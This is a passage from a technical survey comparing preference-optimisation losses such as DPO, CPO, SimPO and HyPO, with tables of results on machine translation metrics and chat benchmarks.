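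An experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, is weak evidence of the drift, because almost any loss that rewards imitation would lead to memorisation in the same setup. The run made 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, about 100 times the usual rate for DPO. With $\lambda=1$, the preferred responses approached a probability of 100% and the KL divergence from the reference model became large, but plain DPO also drifted a long way.

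In Pang and colleagues' experiment, DPO with the behaviour-cloning term beat SFT on the preferred responses by 8 points. If imitation dominated in normal use, the two should have performed alike, so the contrastive term was contributing.

The concern about tuning is more serious. In their study of HyPO, Yuan and colleagues tried five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 when training Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, and 0.03 worked best. The basic form of HyPO, used here, ignores the reference model wherever that model gives the dispreferred response a higher probability than the preferred one.

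| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Pairs the policy ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term, $\lambda=0.03$ | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4% |

The behaviour-cloning term slightly improved one measure but did not improve the raw win rate. Yuan and colleagues chose the term's weight by AlpacaEval 2 score, which should have favoured the SFT version, but HyPO still did better.

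A best weight of 0.03 is closer to Pang and colleagues' weight of 1 than it looks. Yuan and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because the SFT and DPO parts of the loss were then about equal at the start of training. DPO's loss starts at 0.693, so for half the NLL to match it, the NLL must have been about 1.4. That is a normal value per token but far too small for a whole chat response, so the NLL was almost certainly averaged over tokens. The next table converts each setting into the supervised push on one token of a 200-token preferred response, as a percentage of the contrastive push when the margin is zero.

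| Setting | NLL | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Supervised push relative to contrastive push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, as Xu and colleagues write it | Summed | 1 | 0.1 | 2,000% |
| Pang and colleagues | Averaged | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Yuan and colleagues' best weight | Averaged | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | Averaged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4% |

Pang and colleagues use a weight 33 times as large as Yuan and colleagues', but its relative push is only about three times as large because their $\beta$ is also ten times as large. The term was a mild correction in all three studies that added it to DPO. Its push is much stronger in CPO with a summed NLL, and the objection about dominance applies fully there.

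The last row is hard to explain. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 4.6 points on GSM8K, but a supervised push of 0.4% would exceed the contrastive push only at a margin above 6. Either many pairs reached such margins, or some of the gain was due to chance in a single run.

### A separate SFT stage

Another objection is that SFT belongs in its own stage. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* with ORPO and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), both of which add a preference term to an SFT loss. ASFT's preference term raises the odds of the preferred response and lowers the odds of the dispreferred one without comparing the two.

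The experiments compare Llama 3.1 8B models trained on UltraFeedback with the full losses against models trained with the preference terms alone. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Starting model | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and preference terms together | Base model | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT and preference terms together | After SFT | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Preference term alone | After SFT | 24.1 | 16.4 |

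With a separate SFT stage, ORPO's preference term scored about as well as DPO, which reached 23.4. Keeping the SFT loss in the second stage lowered the score by more than 10 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied the log odds by a tunable $\beta$, which the original methods lack. In a related set-up with more SFT data, tuning it raised ORPO's score by another 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. When the separate SFT stage used only 5–10% of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, the methods still reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it.

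The result is strong evidence against ORPO's joint loss for chat, but weaker evidence about a small NLL term in DPO. In ORPO the weight multiplies the preference term, and the best value was 1, the largest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried. Even at that weight, the SFT loss would supply about 60% of the upward push on the preferred response in the running pair. A version with a much lighter SFT loss might have done better.

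Gorbatovski and colleagues also point out that the preference terms of ORPO and ASFT already contain the NLL of the preferred response, so a second copy may be redundant. DPO's contrastive term does not penalise both log-probabilities falling by the same amount, which may help explain why Pang and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. The difference in tasks may also matter, since likelihood displacement is probably less harmful in chat.

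### Limiting the push on the dispreferred response

Instead of pushing the preferred response up, a loss can stop rewarding the model for pushing the dispreferred one down. *Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which replaces the policy's probability of the dispreferred response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\mu\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x),\qquad 0<\mu<1.$$

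The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, so once the dispreferred response is unlikely, the only way to reduce the loss much further is to make the preferred response more likely.

With $\mu=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the running pair has a BDPO loss of 0.581, close to DPO's 0.554. If the chosen response's log-probability then fell from −20 to −30 and the rejected response's from −12 to −40, DPO's loss would drop to 0.116, but BDPO's would rise to 1.124.

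The mixture also weakens the downward push from the start. When the policy equals the reference model, the push on the dispreferred response is half as strong as the push on the preferred one. For the running pair it is 27% as strong, so the preferred response loses probability only if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds 3.7 times $\|g_w\|^2$, compared with 1 times under DPO. This ratio doesn't depend on whether a program sums or averages an NLL, which removes one source of confusion about weights.

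*Rethinking DPO* proves that if the loss on a single pair falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\mu$ of its reference probability, or at least half when $\mu=0.5$. The guarantee is weaker with many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the average score on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The GSM8K column gives accuracy after training on a separate dataset of reasoning problems.

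| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9% |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0% |
| BDPO, $\mu=0.5$ | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0% |

BDPO came first in every column and beat DPO at every value of $\mu$ tested, but its margins over the next best method are below 1 point and each result comes from one run. The NLL term again helped slightly with instructions, but here it didn't help with mathematics. These models had an SFT stage on the preferred responses before preference training, so the result is closer to that of the well-trained Gemma model than to Pang and colleagues'.

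BDPO needs a real reference model, so it can't replace the behaviour-cloning term in CPO. With a uniform reference over 20-token responses, the floor on the dispreferred response's log-probability would be about −217. The running pair's dispreferred response, at −12, could become more than $10^{80}$ times less likely before the floor had any effect. Hejna and colleagues' down-weighting of the dispreferred response and filtering the pairs by CHES score before training both work without a reference model.

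## Results in machine translation

Machine translation suits a method that learns from comparisons because a good model's remaining mistakes are often small, such as a missing phrase. According to Xu and colleagues, it also suits such a method because human translations are a flawed target. Translation researchers call a human translation used as a target or standard a "reference translation", a term unrelated to DPO's reference model.

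### The quality of human translations

To test their claim, Xu and colleagues used FLORES-200, which has the same 2,009 sentences in many languages. They compared its human-written text with outputs from GPT-4 and from ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they later trained with CPO. They scored every translation with two metrics, XCOMET and the largest version of CometKiwi. Each metric is a neural network of about 10 billion parameters, trained to predict human ratings. In this test, both metrics used only the source sentence and the translation. The table gives averages over five languages.

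| Text | Into English, CometKiwi | Into English, XCOMET | Out of English, CometKiwi | Out of English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 85.31 | 88.82 | 87.85 | 94.42 |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 88.33 | 92.68 | 85.62 | 93.07 |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 94.66 | 87.30 | 94.21 |

The human text scores clearly lower only when the translation is into English, and the way FLORES-200 was made may explain this. Its makers took sentences from English Wikimedia sites and hired translators to put them into other languages. The English "references" are therefore the originals, and the foreign "sources" are translations of them. If a translator made a mistake, it lowers the English text's score.

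The paper's example sentence containing "CEP" probably shows this. The English says that this is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years. Martelly was Haiti's president, so this seems to mean the fifth electoral council of his term, but the Chinese says that he was selected for the council for the fifth time. GPT-4 and ALMA translated the Chinese faithfully, and Xu and colleagues present these translations as better than the original.

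For translation from English, the references are real translations, and on average they score slightly higher than either model's output. ALMA's translation still scored higher than the reference for 42% of sentences with CometKiwi and 35% with XCOMET. Picking the best of several candidates therefore makes sense in both directions, but the case against human translations is weaker than the average scores for translation into English suggest.

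### The ALMA-R experiment

For each FLORES-200 sentence, Xu and colleagues collected three translations: the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. They averaged the two metrics' scores for each translation, made the highest-scoring one the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the dispreferred response, and discarded the third. They did this in both directions between English and each of German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, which gave about 20,000 pairs.

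The training data also included pairs in which people had compared translations by GPT-4 and Google Translate, bringing the total to about 22,000 pairs. Leaving these comparisons out changed the average XCOMET score by no more than 0.15.

Training ALMA's 12-million-parameter adapter took one pass over the data, or about 170 updates in batches of 128. The test sets came from WMT, an annual conference that runs a translation competition. The Icelandic set was from 2021, and those for the other languages were from 2022. The last row shows the results for the trained model, ALMA-13B-R.

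| System | Into English, CometKiwi | Into English, XCOMET | Out of English, CometKiwi | Out of English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.10 | 85.77 | 83.47 | 92.85 |
| Competition winners | 81.19 | 87.13 | 84.81 | 93.78 |
| GPT-4 | 82.60 | 89.41 | 83.83 | 93.23 |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
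| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| DPO with the behaviour-cloning term | 82.42 | 89.05 | 84.74 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

CPO scores highest on translation out of English, and GPT-4 is slightly ahead on translation into English. To interpret such gaps, Xu and colleagues use a published calibration that estimates how often human judges agree with a metric about which of two systems is better. For both metrics, a gap of 1.24 corresponds to 80% agreement.

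On this scale, human judgement would match XCOMET's ranking of CPO above ALMA more than 90% of the time for translation into English and about 80% of the time for translation out of English. For translation into English, GPT-4's lead of 0.30 over CPO corresponds to less than 60% agreement, which is close to chance, and CPO's lead of 0.71 over SFT corresponds to less than 70%.

The improvement carried over to the 2023 competition data. Across six directions, the average XCOMET score rose from 87.16 for ALMA to 89.74 for ALMA-R, compared with 88.24 for the competition winners. A 7-billion-parameter version also improved.

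### The contribution of each part of the loss

Adding the behaviour-cloning term to DPO raised its XCOMET score for translation into English from 86.58 to 89.05, close to CPO's 89.11. The term therefore accounted for nearly all of CPO's advantage over DPO in this direction, and removing the reference model made almost no difference. SFT alone provided about 70% of the improvement from ALMA to CPO.

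In translation from English, SFT and DPO each made ALMA slightly worse, but combining them improved it by 0.77 on XCOMET and 2.08 on CometKiwi. Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the combined loss did much better than either of its parts alone.

Replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution added another 0.52 on XCOMET and 1.00 on CometKiwi. This is the experiment's only evidence that dropping the reference model improves quality, and it comes from a single run. The gain may arise because CPO puts more weight than DPO on pairs that the model ranks wrongly at the start of training. ALMA probably ranks many pairs wrongly, because it produced many of the dispreferred translations itself and probably gives its own output a higher probability than GPT-4's or a person's.

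Xu and colleagues also trained ALMA with the contrastive term but without the behaviour-cloning term. This model also did worse than the one trained with the full loss in both translation directions.

### Damaged translations as dispreferred responses

In another test, Xu and colleagues kept the preferred translations but made each dispreferred one by damaging the preferred one, deleting words with 15% probability and swapping neighbouring words with 30% probability. CPO's XCOMET score fell from 89.11 to 88.23 for translation into English and from 94.05 to 92.80 for translation out of English.

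These scores are close to those of SFT, 88.40 and 92.54, so the damaged translations added almost nothing to imitation. The CPO gradient may explain why. The damage removes about four words from a 25-word sentence and reorders several others, which can easily lower its log-probability by 50. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is then 5 and the pair's contrastive weight is below 1% from the start, so only the behaviour-cloning term has much effect. The natural dispreferred translations work better because the model might produce them.

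Obvious errors are still useful in training if the model makes them. GaMS-9B-Instruct, a general Slovene model, sometimes answered in the wrong language, stopped partway through an article or began with a label such as "Slovene translation:". In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) trained it on about 35,000 preference pairs, 45% of which targeted these faults. The rest contrasted two translations whose CometKiwi scores differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

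The rate of language and formatting errors on Wikipedia articles fell from 12% to 0.8%. The COMET score, from the same family of metrics, rose by about 0.04. Vajda and colleagues used plain DPO without a behaviour-cloning term, so DPO's poor result in the ALMA experiment doesn't hold for translation in general.

### The same metrics for training and evaluation

Xu and colleagues used XCOMET and CometKiwi both to choose ALMA-R's training pairs and to evaluate the trained model. If both metrics give high scores to phrasing that people don't prefer, training would teach the model that phrasing, and its scores would rise even if its translations were no better. The researchers offer three arguments against this explanation of the scores.

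They first chose the pairs with only one metric and tested with both. The choice of metric made little difference. In translation out of English, for example, the XCOMET score was 93.97 when CometKiwi chose the pairs and 94.09 when XCOMET chose them. However, Unbabel developed both metrics and trained them on similar data, so they may share faults.

Scores on BLEURT, a neural metric from a different family that compares a translation with a reference translation, are better evidence. They rose from 73.96 to 74.79 for translation into English and from 75.02 to 76.04 for translation out of English.

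The last argument is that metric bias alone can't explain CPO's gains, since SFT and DPO used the same metric-chosen data without reliably raising the metric scores. This argument is weak because CPO may be better at optimising whatever the pairs reward, including a metric's faults.

BLEU, an older metric, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. For translation out of English, BLEU fell from 31.87 for ALMA to 27.03 for ALMA-R, while XCOMET rose from 92.76 to 94.05. For translation into English, BLEU fell only slightly, from 35.82 to 35.45.

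The calibration that Xu and colleagues use also covers BLEU, and the two metrics lead to conflicting predictions. The 4.84-point fall in BLEU would imply at least 85% confidence that human judges prefer the original ALMA, while the rise in CometKiwi would imply at least 90% confidence that they prefer ALMA-R. The calibration is based on comparisons between ordinary systems, which are probably a poor guide when one system was trained on preferences derived from the metric.

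Xu and colleagues respond that BLEU is outdated. The winning Czech-to-English system in the competition scored 64.14 BLEU, far above every other system, but GPT-4's translations scored higher on XCOMET. Xu and colleagues suspect that the winner was trained on text very similar to the test set. A good translation can also use different words from the reference, so a lower BLEU score doesn't prove that quality fell. But a relative drop of 15% shows that training changed the model's wording considerably, and only independent judges can tell whether the new wording is better.

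### Human ratings of ALMA-R

Four people who spoke Chinese and English rated ALMA's and ALMA-R's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences, without knowing which model had produced which translation. On a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation), ALMA averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R averaged 5.16.

The published win rates count a tie as a win for both models. Without the ties, ALMA-R was better on about 150 sentences and worse on about 89. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good, so for this direction the improvement is probably real.

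The study has important limits, though. Each sentence had only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The raters didn't see translations from SFT, DPO, GPT-4 or the competition winners, so only automatic metrics support the claims about matching those systems. The study also covered only one translation direction, into English, whereas the large fall in BLEU occurred in translation out of English.

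### How human references destabilise CPO

Later in 2024, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*) repeated the experiment with the same source sentences, starting model and training code. They varied the metric used to choose the pairs and where the translations came from. They also measured chrF, which resembles BLEU but counts shared sequences of characters. The scores are comparable only within their study.

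| Metric that chose the pairs | Translations in the pairs | Training | Into English, XCOMET | Into English, chrF | Out of English, XCOMET | Out of English, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | None | 87.80 | 58.53 | 91.91 | 49.49 |
| XCOMET | All three | SFT | 89.13 | 59.82 | 92.38 | 50.28 |
| XCOMET | All three | CPO | 89.95 | 59.83 | 92.75 | 47.69 |
| XCOMET | No references | CPO | 89.91 | 60.59 | 92.44 | 50.67 |
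| XCOMET | ALMA's only | CPO | 89.35 | 59.52 | 92.69 | 49.02 |
| chrF | All three | SFT | 87.61 | 56.97 | 92.20 | 50.30 |
| chrF | All three | CPO | 78.51 | 45.32 | 88.89 | 42.50 |
| chrF | No references | CPO | 89.26 | 60.63 | 90.83 | 51.11 |

When the preference pairs were chosen using XCOMET, CPO beat SFT on XCOMET in both directions but lowered chrF for translation out of English, as in the original experiment. When the pairs were chosen using chrF, CPO's performance collapsed, and even chrF fell by 13 points for translation into English.

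The reference translation always scores highest under chrF because it matches itself perfectly, so every preference pair contrasts human text with machine text. The model can then widen the margin by making anything that looks machine-written less likely, including its own good translations.

Wrong labels don't explain the collapse. In another run, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues always made the reference the preferred translation but kept only pairs in which XCOMET scored it higher than the other translation. CPO's XCOMET score for translation into English still fell to 81.95.

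SFT on the same references barely changed XCOMET, so CPO's contrastive term must have caused most of the collapse. That would be surprising if the behaviour-cloning term supplied over 90% of the gradient on preferred tokens, as Xu and colleagues' formula implies when the loss sums over tokens. The collapse is therefore further evidence that their code averages the behaviour-cloning term over tokens instead.

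Removing the references from the pairs prevented the fall in chrF, which measures similarity to the references' wording, but it also removed most of the gain in CometKiwi. For translation out of English, CometKiwi rose from 81.17 to 83.60 with references in the pairs and only to 81.97 without them.

Using only ALMA's own translations was a better compromise. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each sentence and picked pairs whose XCOMET scores were close to those in the original data. The XCOMET results were nearly as good, and chrF for translation out of English fell by 0.47 instead of 1.80.

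They then built nine sets of pairs with different quality levels. CPO did best when the dispreferred translations scored about 90% of what ALMA's normal output scored and the preferred ones about 105%. The best set slightly raised the XCOMET score for translation out of English, to 92.87, but they chose that set by its score on the test data, so the true benefit may be smaller.

### Choosing pairs that the model ranks wrongly

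Metrics can say which translation in a pair is better, but not whether the model already knows. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, select pairs using both the metric's scores and the model's probabilities. One of their two formulas is

$$\text{CR+}=K\big[R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big]+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x),$$

where $R$ is the average of two neural metrics on a scale from 0 to 1 and $K$ is 50. The score is high when the metrics see a large difference in quality and the starting model prefers the worse translation.

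For the running pair, the starting model favours the dispreferred response by 11. If the metrics' scores differ by 0.1, the total is $5+11=16$. The model usually learns less from a pair it already ranks correctly, and the selection algorithm drops such pairs. The formula uses total log-probabilities, so it favours pairs with a long preferred translation and a short dispreferred one. This should matter less in translation, where lengths are usually similar.

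Cui and colleagues sampled 64 translations per sentence from the 7-billion-parameter ALMA model and used the highest-scoring one as the preferred response. Training raised the model's average XCOMET score from 92.03 to 93.11 on a scale of 0 to 100. The same training method with Xu and colleagues' triplet data gave 92.74. Selecting the pair with the largest metric difference, without using the model's probabilities, gave 92.51.

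The training loss in these runs was DPO with a behaviour-cloning term of weight 1, so the comparison concerns the data and not CPO's loss. CRPO's selection method resembles CPO in giving more influence to pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly, though CRPO does this by choosing them and CPO by weighting them.

X-ALMA, a 2024 successor to ALMA-R for 50 languages, addresses another problem, which arises when the preferred and dispreferred translations differ only slightly. The model can lose good wording that the two translations share, which X-ALMA's developers call over-rejection. Their method, adaptive rejection preference optimisation, penalises the dispreferred translation less when the two are similar, as does the text simplification study's variant of CPO-SimPO.

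### Preferences from an older system

All of these methods treat the preferred translation as worth imitating. That assumption can fail when a company replaces its translation system. The company's human feedback usually consists of corrections to the old system's output, and the new model's translations may already be better than the corrected ones. The corrected translations can still be better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide.

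Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, a September 2026 study from Amazon, developed a loss for this case. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be DPO's implicit rewards for the human correction and the old system's output. Without one further component, the loss is

$$\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\lambda\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $y_b$ is the new model's own translation from before training. At the start, the first two terms push down the old output and leave the correction alone. As the margin grows, they push the correction down too, though less strongly. The last term acts only if the model's own translation becomes less likely than it was. The remaining component adds a KL divergence at each token to both rewards.

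The last term is a one-sided form of behaviour cloning with a different target. Liu and colleagues' theory of over-optimisation allows such a target because the baseline responses can come from the starting model.

The experiments used GPT-OSS, a model with 120 billion parameters, and about 24,000 corrected translations from English into Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each new translation for seven kinds of fault. The table shows the change in the share of translations that passed all seven checks.

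| Training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SFT on the corrections | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| DPO with the term for the model's own translation | −0.2 |
| Downward push on both responses | +0.6 |
| Downward push with the term for the model's own translation | +7.4 |
| Full StalePO loss | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 translations and found a similar improvement of 13.8 points, mostly in style and fluency. The share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points, mainly because the model left some words untranslated. For English to Turkish, the full loss improved results by 4.6 points, as judged by Claude without a human check.

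The full StalePO loss had the lowest BLEU score. Measured against the human corrections, SFT raised BLEU from 37.41 to 45.82, while StalePO lowered it to 36.37. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that a fall in BLEU can accompany a real improvement, at least when the references are poor.

Dhaipule and colleagues argue that CPO would be harmful with such data because it imitates the corrections. That is plausible, but they didn't run CPO. They treated SFT as an extreme case of it, and the two gave quite different results in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

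### Errors that the metrics miss

Automatic metrics can produce misleading preference pairs even when the candidate translations are recent. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied translations in which people had marked omitted or invented content. When translations with partial omissions were included, CometKiwi's correlation with the human labels for omissions fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and XCOMET's fell from 0.73 to 0.62. In one example, a model left the English word "evacuated" at the end of a Chinese sentence. CometKiwi scored this translation at 80.08 and a complete translation by GPT-4o-mini at 73.88.

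M2PO corrects the scores before it builds pairs. GPT-4o-mini rates how completely each translation matches its source, and the rating determines whether M2PO multiplies the CometKiwi score by 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. M2PO also gives the translation model's own confidence more weight as training goes on.

M2PO uses eight candidate translations for each source sentence, four from the model and four from GPT-4o-mini. It pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. It then applies the CPO loss to all four pairs and adds a loss on the overall ranking.

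Wang and colleagues trained GemmaX2-28-9B, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, and tested it on translation between English and each of Chinese, German and Japanese. "Coverage" is Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimate of how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps. GRPO and GSPO are forms of online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several translations during training and learns to favour those that score above their average.

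| Training | Score used in training | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| SFT | Corrected | 96.81 | 87.79 |
| ORPO | CometKiwi | 96.47 | 87.86 |
| DPO | CometKiwi | 96.91 | 88.48 |
| CPO | CometKiwi | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| SimPO | CometKiwi | 97.06 | 88.74 |
| GRPO | CometKiwi | 97.14 | 89.01 |
| GRPO | Corrected | 97.55 | 89.15 |
| GSPO | Corrected | 97.76 | 89.28 |
| M2PO | Corrected | 97.87 | 89.67 |

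DPO, CPO and SimPO scored within 0.3 points of each other on both measures, so the choice between them mattered less than the quality of the training signal. Plain DPO, which has no behaviour-cloning term, again improved the model. ORPO, which is close to ordinary SFT, performed about as well as SFT.

Without the check for completeness, M2PO reached 89.28 on XCOMET but 96.99 on coverage, slightly below plain CPO. More thorough training on CometKiwi's preferences therefore raised a related metric, but the translations did not keep more of the source's meaning. The difference in coverage is small, but it is what metric bias would produce.

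In a human evaluation of 450 translations out of English, M2PO raised the average quality rating from 3.53 to 4.37 out of 5, and the share of fully faithful translations from 73% to 89%. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases. The raters didn't see translations from a CPO-trained model, so the evaluation doesn't show how much M2PO adds to CPO.

### Online reinforcement learning and current systems

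With CometKiwi as the only score, GRPO matched CPO on coverage and beat it by 0.42 on XCOMET. Wang and colleagues report that M2PO did better than both reinforcement-learning methods when all three used the same corrected score, and that it trained in an eighth of the time.

The quality comparison between M2PO and online reinforcement learning is uneven because half of M2PO's candidates came from GPT-4o-mini, whereas online reinforcement learning uses the model's own translations. When Wang and colleagues used only GemmaX2's candidates and an open model for the completeness check, M2PO scored 97.37 on coverage and 89.16 on XCOMET. These scores are about the same as GRPO's and slightly below GSPO's. M2PO's lead may therefore come from GPT-4o-mini's translations, although the open model may also have been a weaker judge of completeness.

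M2PO's scores were close to those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, general models from 2024 and early 2025. In 2025, Vajda and colleagues listed DeepL, Claude, GPT and Gemini as the leaders on a public benchmark for English to Slovene. The developers of these commercial systems have published little about how they train them for translation, so it isn't clear whether any of them uses CPO or a similar loss.

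InfiniSST, a research system for translating live speech, had the best translation quality in the low-latency track of a 2025 competition. It was trained with SFT on synthetic examples. It translates while the speaker is still talking, so it has to balance quality against delay. Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added a GRPO stage to this design in *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*.

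The reward combines the neural metric MetricX with a measure of delay. A model can easily reduce delay by translating too early, so the reward counts speed only when a sentence's quality is above a threshold. At an average delay of 1.5 seconds, the new stage raised COMET by more than 7 points and BLEURT by 4 over the strongest baseline. Neither metric was part of the reward, so these gains are more convincing than a rise in MetricX alone.

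Ouyang and colleagues kept a reference model and a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. Training took about 20 hours for 500 steps on 24 H100 GPUs, eight of which only calculated rewards. The memory and time that CPO saves by dropping the reference model would be a small part of the total used in this training.

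## Results in chat, reasoning and other tasks

CPO's lead over DPO in translation does not carry over to chat. When Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO in 2024, they compared it with CPO, DPO and several other methods on four chat models. On all four, CPO had a lower length-corrected score than DPO, and SimPO had the highest. The same CPO models usually did better than the DPO and SimPO models on school mathematics problems, so the ranking depends on the task.

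### Chat benchmarks

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each from two starting points. In the base setup, they ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations and then trained on the answers in UltraFeedback. In the instruct setup, they started from the developer's released chat model. That model wrote five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a ranking model called PairRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair.

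The comparison used AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical queries, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and a judge model grades the answers from 1 to 10. The methods' MT-Bench scores barely differed. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | CPO | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
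|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base with SFT | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 8.4 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 6.2 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| | Arena-Hard | 1.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 14.7 | 28.8 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 34.8 |
| | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
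| Llama 3 8B, base with SFT | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 6.2 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.6 | 13.7 | 10.6 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| | Arena-Hard | 3.3 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 26.0 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 25.3 | 32.2 | 27.4 | 37.9 | 40.5 |
| | Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

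The paper reports two sets of CPO scores for the base models, apparently because some rows changed places. The table uses the set from the detailed results in the appendix. The main results give CPO 10.8, 8.1 and 5.8 for the Llama base model, and 6.9 on Arena-Hard for the Mistral base model. CPO scores lower than DPO on both models in either set.

The 2026 HyPO study repeated the comparison on the same four kinds of starting model and found the same order on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores, with SimPO first, DPO second and CPO last. This order held in all eight comparisons, although DPO led CPO by only 0.2 points in one of them.

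### Length, judges and tuning

The odd result is that CPO came first on Arena-Hard with the instruction-tuned Mistral. Its 95% confidence interval is 20.8 to 25.0 and SimPO's is 18.8 to 22.7, so CPO's lead over SimPO may be due to chance. Its lead over DPO probably isn't, since DPO's interval ends at 18.0.

Meng and colleagues suspect that length explains this CPO model's Arena-Hard result. Arena-Hard does not correct for length, and the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 3,245 characters, compared with 2,193 for SimPO and 1,808 for DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores fit this explanation, since CPO leads DPO by 3.9 points before the length correction and trails it by 3.0 points after.

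But length alone isn't enough to score well on Arena-Hard. IPO's answers were 43% longer than DPO's, yet its score was almost identical, at 16.2. CPO's long answers must have had some other quality that the judge scored highly. Users who prefer shorter answers may not rate them as highly.

The choice of judge can affect scores more than the choice of method. On MT-Bench, the DPO-trained Mistral base model scored 7.3 with GPT-4 as the judge and 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo. With either judge, SimPO's score was within 0.1 of DPO's.

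Tuning matters at least as much as the choice of loss. Four studies of these methods trained a Mistral 7B base model with DPO on UltraFeedback, and their best length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores range from 15.1 to 22.6. Meng and colleagues' SimPO score of 21.5 falls inside that range. Scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which loss is better, and even comparisons within one paper depend on how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method.

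Meng and colleagues tuned more carefully than most. They searched four learning rates for every method, with three values of $\beta$ for DPO and CPO and 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. But they fixed the weight of CPO's behaviour-cloning term at 1, although they tried four weights between 0.1 and 10 for the SFT terms in RRHF and SLiC-HF. In the HyPO study, the best weight for such a term in DPO was 0.03, so CPO might have done better in chat with a smaller weight.

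Better preference labels also raised the scores more than switching from DPO to SimPO did. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, for the instruction-tuned Llama, the length-corrected score rose from 40.3 to 48.2 for DPO, from 44.7 to 53.7 for SimPO and from 28.9 to 34.1 for CPO. DPO and SimPO then had the same raw win rate, 47.5, and SimPO's remaining advantage was its shorter answers.

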